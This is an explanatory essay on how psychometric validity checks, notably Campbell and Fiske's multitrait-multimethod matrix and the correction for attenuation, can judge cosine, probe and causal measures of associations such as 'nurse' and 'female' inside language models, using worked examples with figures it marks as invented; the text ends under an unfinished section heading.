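# Convergent and discriminant validity of measures of internal associations in neural networks

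## Three ways to measure an association inside a neural network

Psychologists often measure things that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. To check whether a measure is good, they look for convergent validity, which is evidence that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure does not respond to things it is not meant to measure. Researchers who study neural networks have recently run into the same difficulty, because they want to measure how strongly a network links one concept to another, which also cannot be observed directly.

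A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. It learns to do this from large amounts of human writing, and in the process it picks up links between concepts, including stereotypes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that after the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2, an early language model, gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. Those words leave the nurse's gender open, so the difference must come from an association the network learned, which is a link inside the network between two concepts, here "nurse" and "female".

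The two probabilities reflect the association's effect in one sentence. Researchers measure the association itself inside the network in three main ways. A cosine measure compares the directions of the vectors that represent the two concepts. A probe measure uses a small classifier trained to predict one concept from the network's internal state. A causal measure is the change in the network's output when someone alters that state.

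Suppose a researcher uses all three measures to test the association between "nurse" and "female" in one network. The vector for "nurse" lies much closer to the female words than to the male ones, and the probe also strongly classifies "nurse" as female. But when the researcher alters the part of the state that the probe relies on, the probability of "she" hardly changes. The association is strong by the first two measures and weak by the third. One of the scores may be wrong or noisy, or each may accurately measure something different. If a company retrains the network to weaken the stereotype, and the cosine score falls while the causal score stays the same, whether the company should conclude that the retraining worked depends on which score it trusts.

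### Hidden states as vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors of a token and its neighbours and adds the result to the token's own vector. The running total after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares three models whose hidden states each have several thousand entries.

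Older systems such as GloVe assign each word a single fixed vector, typically of about 300 numbers, computed from how often words occur near one another. A language model instead produces a different hidden state for "nurse" in each sentence and at each layer. A researcher therefore has to choose which sentences and layers to measure, and two researchers who choose differently may get different scores from the same network.

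Words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this similarity with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

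### The cosine measure

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the best-known cosine measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The final version appeared in *Science* as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that infers a link between two concepts from how quickly people can pair them. WEAT replaces speed with closeness between vectors.

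The test needs two lists of attribute words, A and B (say, female words and male words), and two lists of target words, X and Y (say, two groups of occupations). For a single word w, the score is

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

and for the two target lists the test reports an effect size:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

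The cosines in this example are invented. A contains "woman" and "she", B contains "man" and "he", X contains "nurse" and "librarian", and Y contains "programmer" and "mechanic".

| Word | woman | she | man | he | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| librarian | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| programmer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| mechanic | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

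The mean cosine of "nurse" with the female words is 0.55 and with the male words 0.30, so its s is 0.25. The mean of s is 0.20 over X and −0.15 over Y, a difference of 0.35. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.182, so the effect size is 1.92. (This uses the population formula, which divides by the number of words. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample formula, which divides by one less and would give an effect size of 1.67.) WEAT also includes a significance test, which measures how often a random regrouping of the target words would produce a larger difference. Real applications need longer lists, because four words can be split evenly between X and Y in only six ways, so even the most extreme grouping has a one in six chance of arising at random.

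An effect size of 1.92 is close to the maximum, since Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that it can never exceed 2 with the population formula. The associations could still be weak, however. If every s in the table were divided by ten, the effect size would still be 1.92, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the difference. Schröder and colleagues also prove that an effect size of zero does not show that the individual words are neutral. For example, if the same four words were regrouped so that X held "nurse" and "mechanic" and Y held "librarian" and "programmer", both lists would have a mean s of 0.025 and the effect size would be exactly zero, although each word would still lean one way or the other.

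So the effect size describes a contrast between two lists, while s is the score for "nurse" itself. Schröder and colleagues show that s is a projection of the word's vector on the direction from the average male word to the average female word, and that its largest possible value depends on the distance between those two averages. That distance differs from network to network, so an s of 0.25 can reflect associations of different strengths in different networks.

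Cosine scores can still match real-world data. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues computed a standardized version of s for 50 occupation words, including "nurse" and "programmer", and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in American labour statistics. But in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, a review of bias measures from the standpoint of psychological testing, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) note that WEAT does not seem to predict bias in tasks that use the same vectors. They add that word lists with similar meanings sometimes give contradictory results.

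WEAT was designed for fixed word vectors, so it has to be adapted for language models. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) runs each word through BERT on its own, computes WEAT separately at every hidden layer, and reports the average effect size. However, a word like "nurse" rarely appears alone, and its hidden state may be different in an ordinary sentence.

### The probe measure

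A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's hidden states without changing the network. To build one for gender, a researcher collects sentences that are plainly about women or plainly about men, runs them through the network, saves the hidden state h at a chosen token and layer, and labels it 1 for female or 0 for male. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of h by a weight, sums the products, and adds a constant b, which gives the score w·h + b, where w is the vector of weights. Logistic regression converts this score into a probability and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on hidden states not used in training.

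The mean difference is a direction computed by subtracting the average hidden state of the male examples from that of the female examples, which takes less computation than logistic regression. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, the mean difference uses only the two averages, whereas logistic regression draws on every training example and can therefore find a direction that separates the two classes better.

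Two figures commonly summarize how well a probe performs. Accuracy is the share of examples it puts on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. Suppose a probe scores three female examples at 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and three male ones at 0.8, −0.5 and −1.4. With the threshold at zero, it gets five of the six right, an accuracy of 83%. It scores the female example higher in eight of the nine female–male pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. If all six scores rise by 1, accuracy drops to 67% because a second male example crosses the threshold, but AUROC stays the same because the order has not changed.

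A probe's accuracy and AUROC both depend on the set of examples used to compute them. This is true even of AUROC, which needs no threshold. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) writes the difference in AUROC between two scores as a weighted sum of comparisons between groups of examples, with weights that vary with the size of each group. A probe score, by contrast, belongs to a single input. It is easy to report one kind of measure when the other is needed. If a probe separates "she" sentences from "he" sentences with 97% accuracy, gender is easy to read off the hidden states, but it does not follow that the network associates nurses with women. Testing for that association requires applying the trained probe to a sentence that leaves gender open, such as "The nurse said that", and checking which side of the threshold the hidden state falls on and how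 far from it. That distance could be close to zero even if the probe is very accurate.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, use this method on models that take images as well as text. They trained a probe on images of people whose gender was visible, and it reached 97% accuracy on such images at one layer. They then applied it to images of workers, including nurses, whose faces and other gender cues were hidden, and used the probability of "female" that it computed for each image as the measure of association. This measure assumes that a direction that separates visible women from visible men still represents gender when the gender is not visible, and no accuracy figure can check that assumption.

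*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, reports that a probe's performance depends on the type of classifier and the labelled data as well as on the network. It also stresses that a probe can succeed with information the network does not use in its own predictions, because the researcher trains the probe separately, after the network is finished.

### The causal measure

A causal measure requires an intervention. Commonly, the researcher overwrites or shifts part of the hidden state, runs the rest of the network's computation, and records how the output changes.

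Ablation, the crudest form of intervention, overwrites part of the network's activity with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in the network. Studies of gender bias usually measure the change in the probability of certain words. *GKnow* (2026) reports that switching off gender-related neurons in the model OLMo made personal pronouns less probable, as hoped, but also made unexpected words such as verbs more probable. A fall in the probability of "she" can therefore mean that the association is gone, or that the network no longer predicts a pronoun at all.

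Activation patching is more precise because it replaces a component's activity with natural activity from another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs of the network. In the clean run, the network processes one prompt, such as "The nurse said that", and the researcher saves its internal activity. In the corrupted run, it processes a similar prompt, such as "The man said that". In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component set to its saved value from the clean run. If "she" becomes more probable than in the corrupted run, the component carries something that favours "she".

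The measured effect of a patch depends on whether it is calculated from probabilities or from logits. After "The man said that", Vig and colleagues found a probability of 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he". Suppose that patching one component raises "she" to 10% and lowers "he" to 8%. The probability of "she" has then risen by 7.6 of the 20 percentage points between the man prompt and the nurse prompt, or 38% of the way. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference. A logit is the raw number that the network computes for a word before converting it into a probability, and the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The logit difference between "she" and "he" is −2.57 on the man prompt and 1.98 on the nurse prompt. The same patch raises it from −2.57 to 0.22, which is 61% of the way.

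Vig and colleagues patched in the other direction, leaving "nurse" in the sentence and setting individual components to the values they would have had for "man". They measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", which is 0.14 for the nurse prompt and 13.1 for the man prompt. The indirect effect through a component is the change in this ratio when only that component takes its "man" value. In a small version of GPT-2 and on a different set of sentences, changing 10 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) had as much effect as changing all 144.

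The conclusion also depends on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring clean activity in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting corrupted activity in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components each suffice to produce "she", corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The choice of prompts matters too, because "nurse" and "man" differ in occupation as well as gender, so the patch carries more than the association. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, narrow the patch by learning which directions in the hidden state to swap. They then count how often the patched network chooses the stereotypical pronoun for the occupation in the other sentence. At the best layer of each of six models, it did so between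 60% and 90% of the time.

Steering adds to the hidden state h instead of replacing it. The researcher takes a direction for "female", often the mean difference, adds a multiple of it to h, and records how far the output shifts. A large enough addition will change almost any output, so the researcher needs to control for its size. Sadeghi and Becker do this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which they measure by how much the intervention changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences. They also find that the best direction for probing is not the best one for steering.

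### What would make one of them the standard

Physical fitness is a useful comparison because it can't be observed directly either. A tester can take a person's resting pulse, time them over a mile, or measure how much oxygen they use on a treadmill. Fitness is the construct, a property inferred from measurements, and each of the three procedures is an operationalization, a concrete way of producing a score for it. The scores vary partly because people differ in fitness and partly because of accidents such as wind or poor sleep. Reliability is the share of variance that is not random error, so if such accidents account for a fifth of the variance in mile times, the mile run has a reliability of 0.8. When the three procedures disagree about someone, doctors generally go by the treadmill. They use it as their reference standard, the measure against which they judge the others, because endurance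 depends directly on how much oxygen the body can take up and use.

In a neural network, the association between "nurse" and "female" is the construct, and cosine, probe and causal measures are operationalizations of it. Van der Wal and colleagues recommend the same distinction for bias in language models generally. They argue that researchers can make progress without an agreed definition of bias, much as psychologists have with intelligence, as long as they state their assumptions. They also warn that reliability is harder to assess in language models than in people. If the score for a rare word is unstable, the measure may be unreliable, or the network may have seen the word too few times to learn a stable vector for it. Two noisy scores will often disagree even if they measure the same thing.

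Noise is probably not the whole explanation, though. Sometimes the measures agree, as in *Guilt by Association* (2026), where mentioning a concept that WEAT scores as female or male pushed every model tested toward the matching pronoun. In other studies they disagree sharply. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), adding a gender direction to the hidden state of the language model Llama-2-7B made words of the opposite gender more probable than words of the original one in 92.6% of cases. Yet new probes trained on the altered states recovered the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the intervention. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between their probe and a score based on cosines. In their images of babysitters, the internal scores leaned female, but all four models, when required to guess, answered "male" for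 72% to 97% of the images. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that a probe can find in the hidden states but that steering does not affect.

There are four reasonable answers to whether one of the three scores should be the standard for the others when they disagree. The first is that causal effect is the standard, because the network doesn't use an association if altering it makes no difference. The second is to use the network's behaviour as the standard and accept an internal measure only so far as it predicts that behaviour. The third is that the measures capture different properties, such as where a concept lies, whether it is readable and whether the network uses it, so a disagreement need not be an error. The fourth is to have no single standard and judge all the measures together by the pattern of agreement among them across many associations.

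## How a multitrait-multimethod matrix is built and read

Measures are hard to judge by their pattern of agreement because two scores can correlate either because they measure the same thing or because the same procedure produced them. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.) In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at .63 with ratings of their voices, which is too high to reflect only a real relation between the two traits. A rater who thinks well of a teacher tends to give high marks for everything, so the rating procedure creates part of the correlation. This is called a method effect, a correlation between scores that comes from obtaining them in the same way.

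Thorndike spotted the problem using common sense, which is less help with a neural network because nobody knows in advance how strongly the association of "nurse" with "female" should correlate with its association with, say, low prestige. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a design that does not depend on such intuitions. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates every score with every other in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For a network, each trait is an association, and each method is a way of measuring it.

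The design needs several traits and several methods. If a researcher measures two traits by one method and the scores correlate highly, the traits may really go together or the method may have inflated both scores. If the researcher measures one trait by two methods and the scores correlate at .40, the researcher has nothing to compare the .40 with, and two unrelated traits might have correlated just as highly under those methods.

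### Four kinds of entry

Every number in the matrix is one of four kinds, which Campbell and Fiske illustrate with data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and a word-association test provided a second score for each trait.

| Kind of entry | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | Courtesy rated by peers, measured twice | .82 |
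| Same trait, different methods | Courtesy rated by peers and courtesy on the word test | .13 |
| Different traits, same method | Courtesy and honesty, both rated by peers | .74 |
| Different traits, different methods | Honesty rated by peers and courtesy on the word test | .14 |

The peer ratings are highly reliable, but the ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate almost as highly with each other as each does with itself, so the children were probably reporting one general impression of a classmate. The word test gives no evidence that they told the two traits apart, because its courtesy score correlates no more highly with the peer ratings of courtesy than with those of honesty.

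Reliability and validity differ in degree. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Agreement between two cosine scores computed from slightly different lists of female words is close to reliability, while agreement between a cosine score and a causal score is close to validity. Agreement between a cosine score and a probe score is somewhere in between, because both scores depend on where a vector lies along some direction and neither requires changing the network.

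Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Scores for the same trait obtained by different methods should correlate, significantly above zero and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. This is the evidence for convergent validity.
- Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
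- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses.

Everything after the first item is evidence of discriminant validity. Two measures of courtesy should agree better than a measure of courtesy and a measure of honesty that use different methods, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even this comparison. They expected most tests to fail when the comparison was between different traits measured by the same method. In a 1937 study of rats, for example, measures of hunger and thirst that both used an activity wheel correlated at .87, while the activity wheel and obstruction box measures of hunger correlated at only .48.

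### A worked matrix

The numbers in this matrix are invented. A researcher takes 100 occupation words in one language model and scores each word's association with gender, prestige and danger. Each association gets a cosine score, a probe score and a causal score, so "nurse" has nine scores. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between scores for the same association are in bold. All three associations have the same values to keep the example simple.

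| | Cosine: gender | Cosine: prestige | Cosine: danger | Probe: gender | Probe: prestige | Probe: danger | Causal: gender | Causal: prestige | Causal: danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine: gender | (.90) | | | | | | | | |
| Cosine: prestige | .60 | (.90) | | | | | | | |
| Cosine: danger | .60 | .60 | (.90) | | | | | | |
| Probe: gender | **.55** | .10 | .10 | (.85) | | | | | |
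| Probe: prestige | .10 | **.55** | .10 | .35 | (.85) | | | | |
| Probe: danger | .10 | .10 | **.55** | .35 | .35 | (.85) | | | |
| Causal: gender | **.25** | .10 | .10 | **.30** | .10 | .10 | (.70) | | |
| Causal: prestige | .10 | **.25** | .10 | .10 | **.30** | .10 | .15 | (.70) | |
| Causal: danger | .10 | .10 | **.25** | .10 | .10 | **.30** | .15 | .15 | (.70) |

The bold entries are all significantly above zero, since with 100 words any correlation above about .20 passes the usual 5% test. Whether they are strong enough to pursue is a matter of judgement. The cosine and probe measures agree fairly well, at .55. The causal measure agrees weakly with both, and its correlation with the cosine measure is .25, with a 95% confidence interval from .06 to .43.

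Psychologists have often had to work with agreement this weak. Campbell and Fiske chose, as a good example, a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists who rated themselves on 22 traits and were also rated by teammates and staff. For the four best traits, the correlations between self-ratings and teammates' ratings were between .31 and .46. Agreement is not always stronger in newer matrices. Tripathi, Arora and Chakrabarti (2025), in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes*, compared two ways of assessing physical strain in 46 people doing factory-type work. One covered the whole task and the other only its most demanding activities. Scores for the same trait correlated at only .149 to .243, too low to be significant in a sample that small.

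All the bold entries also exceed .10, the correlation between different associations measured by different methods. The margin is large for the cosine and probe measures. For the cosine and causal measures it is .15, and with 100 words a single difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but it is stronger evidence here because it recurs for all three associations.

The measures differ most when the comparison is with different associations under the same method.

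| Measure | Different associations, same method | Same association, other methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | .60 | .55 with probe, .25 with causal | Fails against both |
| Probe | .35 | .55 with cosine, .30 with causal | Passes against cosine, fails against causal |
| Causal | .15 | .25 with cosine, .30 with probe | Passes against both |

The cosine measure fails because its scores for different associations correlate more strongly with each other (.60) than with probe scores for the same association (.55). A word's cosine score for prestige therefore predicts its cosine score for gender better than its probe score for gender does. The gap between .60 and .55 is small, and ruling out chance for any one pair of associations would require scores for about 1,400 words, but the gap between .60 and .25 is too large to attribute to chance.

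The causal measure passes although it agrees least with the others, because its scores for gender, prestige and danger hardly correlate with one another. Passing this comparison therefore does not show that a measure is good. Noise lowers correlations, so a measure can pass just because it is noisy. Low reliability in one test may also exaggerate the apparent method effect in another, as Campbell and Fiske point out. Here, noise in the causal scores lowers their correlation with the cosine scores but does not change the .60, which makes the cosine measure look worse.

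The requirement about patterns cannot be checked in the invented matrix, because every pair of associations has the same correlation. Suppose instead that the cosine scores correlated at .70 for gender and prestige, .60 for gender and danger, and .50 for prestige and danger, and that the causal scores correlated at .25, .15 and .05 for the same pairs. The causal correlations would be lower, but the pairs would rank in the same order. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, summarize such a match with a profile-similarity index, the correlation between the two lists. It would be 1 here, and −1 if the causal values ran in the opposite order. With only three pairs, the index can be high by chance. They also list a corollary, that the average correlation among different traits should be similar under every method. The invented matrix clearly fails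 this requirement, with averages of .60, .35 and .15.

### Where a method effect might come from

Campbell and Fiske estimate the size of a method effect from the matrix by comparing the correlation between two traits under one method with the correlation between the same traits under different methods. Subtracting the second from the first gives .60 − .10 = .50 for the cosine measure, .25 for the probe and .05 for the causal measure. The comparison assumes that the measures are about equally reliable. These are not, but their reliabilities differ too little to account for the gap between .50 and .05.

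A method effect this large in cosine scores would not be surprising, because the gender, prestige and danger scores for "nurse" all come from the same vector. Anything odd about that vector can affect all three. van der Wal and colleagues note, for instance, that the Word Embedding Association Test is very sensitive to word frequency in the training text. If rare words tend to lie in one part of the space, they may get low scores for every association.

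The cosine score for gender correlates at only .10 with the probe score for danger. This correlation should be higher if the two associations really do go together in the network, for example if the occupations it links with men are also the ones it links with danger. But even the .10 is ambiguous. Campbell and Fiske warn that such a value may reflect a real relation between the traits or overlap between the methods, and that a value of zero can arise when the two cancel out. In practice, they hope for evidence of relative validity, meaning that scores for the same trait agree better than overlap between the methods alone would produce. A correlation of .55 between cosine and probe scores for the same association would be much less impressive if the two measures correlated at .40 for different associations.

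A measure with a strong method effect can still contain useful information about the trait. Suppose the researcher puts all the scores on a common scale and subtracts each word's prestige score from its gender score. Whatever raised both cosine scores equally then drops out. The cosine differences correlate with the probe differences at

(.55 − .10) / √((1 − .60) × (1 − .35)) = .88

which is far above the original .55. The same subtraction gives only .26 for the cosine and causal measures and .27 for the probe and causal measures. So the cosine and probe measures largely agree about whether a given word leans more toward gender or toward prestige, relative to other words, and the causal measure agrees with neither. A researcher who stopped at the failed comparison would have missed this.

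What counts as a method effect also depends on the researcher's purpose. Campbell and Fiske observe that a habit of agreeing with every question is a nuisance to one tester but a trait to another studying acquiescence. Marsh and colleagues go further and treat the two sides of the matrix as equals. In data from 18,047 school students, confidence in mathematics correlated at .51 with confidence in physics and at .35 with motivation to study mathematics for its rewards. That difference of .16 is a success for someone studying confidence but a failure for someone studying attitudes to mathematics as a whole. Similarly, for a researcher studying how word frequency shapes a network's vectors, the .60 in the cosine scores might be the interesting part.

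### How much of the disagreement is noise

Random error lowers correlations, so before reading anything into the weak agreement of the causal measure, the researcher should check how much of it is due to noise. Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Each score is a true value plus a random error. If the errors in x are unrelated to the errors in y, they add nothing to the covariance between x and y, but they increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the errors make the denominator too large. The standard deviation of the true values in x is the standard deviation of x times the square root of its reliability, and the same holds for y. Dividing the observed correlation by the square roots of the two reliabilities therefore gives the correlation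 between the true values.

| Pair of measures | Observed | Calculation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and probe | .55 | .55 / √(.90 × .85) | .63 |
| Cosine and causal | .25 | .25 / √(.90 × .70) | .31 |
| Probe and causal | .30 | .30 / √(.85 × .70) | .39 |

Random error explains little of the disagreement between the cosine and causal measures. Without it, they would correlate at .31 and share only about 10% of their variance. If random error explained all of the disagreement, and the cosine measure's reliability were still .90, the causal measure's reliability would have to be about .07, but it is .70.

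Schumacker stresses in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that correcting a correlation for attenuation does not improve the measures themselves, and that corrected values are unsuitable for significance tests and not directly comparable with uncorrected ones. The correction can still help to show whether a correlation is low because the measures are noisy or because they are really unrelated.

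A corrected correlation sometimes exceeds 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and Schumacker takes this as a sign that the errors are not random. In the invented matrix, if the errors in a word's gender and prestige scores were independent, the differences between those scores would have reliabilities of .75 for the cosine measure and .77 for the probe, and the correlation of .88 would correct to 1.16. The errors must therefore be shared within a method, so that whatever disturbs a word's cosine score for gender also disturbs its cosine score for prestige. Campbell and Fiske expected errors to correlate within a method and be independent across methods, so the correction is appropriate for the bold entries but not for the .60, .35 and .15.

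Different methods can share errors when they use the same inputs. If a researcher computes the cosine and probe scores from the same ten sentences about nurses, one unusual sentence can shift both scores in the same direction and make the measures seem to agree. Using different sentences for each method avoids this.

Once noise is largely ruled out, Campbell and Fiske offer three possible explanations for disagreement between two methods. Both methods may be inadequate. One may measure something else, and if its scores correlate with those for another trait in the matrix, that correlation hints at what it measures. Or the trait may not be a single thing, so that each method picks up something specific to itself. The matrix rarely shows which explanation is right. Later researchers have fitted statistical models that estimate trait and method variance separately, but these models require their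 own assumptions.

Sometimes researchers should discard the trait itself. In the 1930s psychologists had tests of "social intelligence", with parts that covered memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. Those parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, and generally correlated at least as strongly with tests of ordinary mental ability. Fiske (1997), in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, recalls the case as a warning to researchers who readily discard a method but keep their constructs. He contrasts psychology with the measurement of temperature, where about twenty different methods agree closely and physicists have a theory of why each one works. Where no such theory exists, he recommends the matrix as a temporary substitute. Researchers can observe every number in a neural network's computation, but they have no accepted theory of how an association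 should show up in a cosine, a probe score and a causal effect.

### What plays the part of the people tested

Campbell and Fiske correlated scores across people, but a study of networks has to correlate them across something else, such as the words in the invented matrix. Van der Wal and colleagues call this kind of choice a "translation step" from psychology to language models. They argue that researchers should state it openly, because there are several options and choosing among them is not trivial. Even "the model" is ambiguous, since it could mean a general-purpose model or one trained further for a particular job.

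| What plays the part of the people | Question the correlation answers |
|---|---|
| Words in one model | Do the measures agree on which occupations have the strongest association in this network? |
| Random seeds | When one training run produces a stronger association than another by one measure, does it also do so by the other measure? |
| Different models | Do the measures agree on which models have the strongest association? |

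A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. Training the same design on the same text with 50 different seeds gives 50 slightly different networks.

These questions can have different answers for the same pair of measures. Suppose the cosine and causal measures rank 100 occupations in the same order in every network. They could still rank the networks differently by strength of stereotype, because the same cosine score can reflect a stronger association in one network than in another. Conversely, two measures might both score one network as more stereotyped overall but differ on whether "nurse" or "librarian" is the most strongly stereotyped occupation.

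A company that retrains its network to weaken a stereotype needs to know whether the measures agree about how associations change between versions. A matrix computed across words in one version does not show this, even if its correlations support convergent and discriminant validity.

Words are the easiest choice because a researcher can score hundreds of them in an afternoon. But "nurse", "midwife" and "carer" probably have similar vectors and similar scores, so 100 occupations may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. Campbell and Fiske also note that correlations shrink when the people tested differ little on a trait, which they consider especially misleading when the range is narrow for some traits and wide for others. Similarly, a list of occupations that runs from nurse to mechanic but leaves out soldiers and miners has a wide range for gender and a narrow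 one for danger. The three measures of danger would then correlate poorly even if nothing were wrong with them.

The same problem is likely to be worse when networks differ only in their random seed. Suppose two measures respond to exactly the same association, and each adds independent random error with a variance of .25. Across very different models, the association might have a variance of 1, so the measures would correlate at 1 / 1.25 = .80. Across seeds of one design, the association might have a variance of only .05, and the same two measures would correlate at .05 / .30 = .17, because most of the variance in their scores would be random error.

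### Reliability has to match the choice

The reliabilities in the correction must be calculated across the same units as the correlations. Schumacker makes this point for ordinary tests, where correlations across people require the reliability of people's scores, and correlations across questions that of the questions' scores. If a matrix correlates scores across words, the researcher needs to know how consistently the measure ranks words. It could rank models much more or less consistently.

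Running the same sentence through a trained network twice and recomputing the cosine gives an identical answer, which misleadingly suggests perfect reliability. To estimate reliability, a researcher has to vary something that should not affect the result. van der Wal and colleagues describe several ways to do this for measures of bias in language models, and most also apply to measures of association.

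One kind of reliability is internal consistency, the agreement among the parts of a measure. For example, a researcher might compute each word's causal effect from 20 sentences, split the sentences into two sets of 10 and correlate the results across words. If the halves correlate at .54, the standard formula for doubling a test's length gives 2 × .54 / (1 + .54) = .70 for the full set, which is the causal reliability in the invented matrix. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency, is roughly the average of this corrected value over all possible splits into halves. High consistency is not always a good sign, since 20 copies of one sentence would agree perfectly.

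Another option is parallel-form reliability, the agreement between two versions of a measure designed to be equivalent, such as two wordings of the same prompt or two lists of female words. Van der Wal and colleagues report some evidence that bias scores from prompts change with the wording.

Van der Wal and colleagues also describe three ways to adapt test–retest reliability, which for people means giving the same test on two occasions. A researcher can retrain the network with a new seed, retrain it on a comparable body of text, or measure it at two nearby points late in training, when its associations should have settled. Retraining is expensive for large models, and the results are hard to interpret. In the work they review, gender bias scores were consistent across seeds for fixed word vectors but inconsistent for the language model BERT. The BERT scores may be unreliable, or BERT may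 really learn different amounts of bias from one run to the next. Measuring each BERT network with two parallel versions of the test would help to separate these explanations. If the same networks score as the most biased on both versions, the networks really differ.

### Few models and related models

Anyone who wants to compare products would naturally test different models, as recent studies of AI systems have done. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether 56 benchmarks rank models alike, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates questionnaire scores across 25 models. But there are not many models to test, and van der Wal and colleagues remark that testing hundreds of people is trivial compared with testing hundreds of language models.

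With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the 5% level, so the correlations of .25 and .30 in the invented matrix would usually go undetected. The .55 would have a 95% confidence interval from .20 to .78, which is consistent with either weak or strong agreement.

Those figures also assume that the 25 models are independent, which is seldom true. Companies release models in families that share a design and much of their training data, and developers build new models from existing ones. Suppose there are two families of equal size. The cosine and causal scores are unrelated within each family, but one family scores two standard deviations higher than the other on both. The two measures then correlate at .50 across all the models. That correlation comes from a single difference between two families, so adding more models from the same families would make it look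 more certain without adding much evidence.

General ability can have a similar effect. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of small models that score low on a prompt-based test of bias because they cannot follow the prompt and answer roughly at random. Larger models follow it and score higher. If ability raises scores on many tests this way, the scores will correlate across models even when the tests measure different associations by different methods. If those correlations were .50, a correlation of .55 between two methods' scores for the same association would be weak evidence that both methods measure it. Campbell and Fiske recommend including at least two traits that should be independent. If even the scores for those traits correlate across models, the researcher has reason to suspect that the scores share a cause other than the associations.

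## The case for causal effect as the reference standard

A multitrait-multimethod matrix treats the cosine, probe and causal measures equally, so a weak correlation between two of them counts against both. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, would object to treating them equally. In their view, a model's association between "nurse" and "female" matters because the model might use it to pick a pronoun or rank job applicants. An association that the model never uses does no harm, even if a probe can easily detect it. They would argue that only an intervention can show that a model uses an association, so researchers should believe the causal measure when the measures disagree.

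The argument builds on Belinkov's warning that a probe can detect information the network does not use. After "The nurse said that", the hidden state may encode the topic, the word order, the formality of the sentence and the nurse's likely gender, but the later layers may use only some of this information. A cosine score has the same limitation, because it describes where a vector lies but not what the next layer does with it.

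### Matching the claim to the evidence

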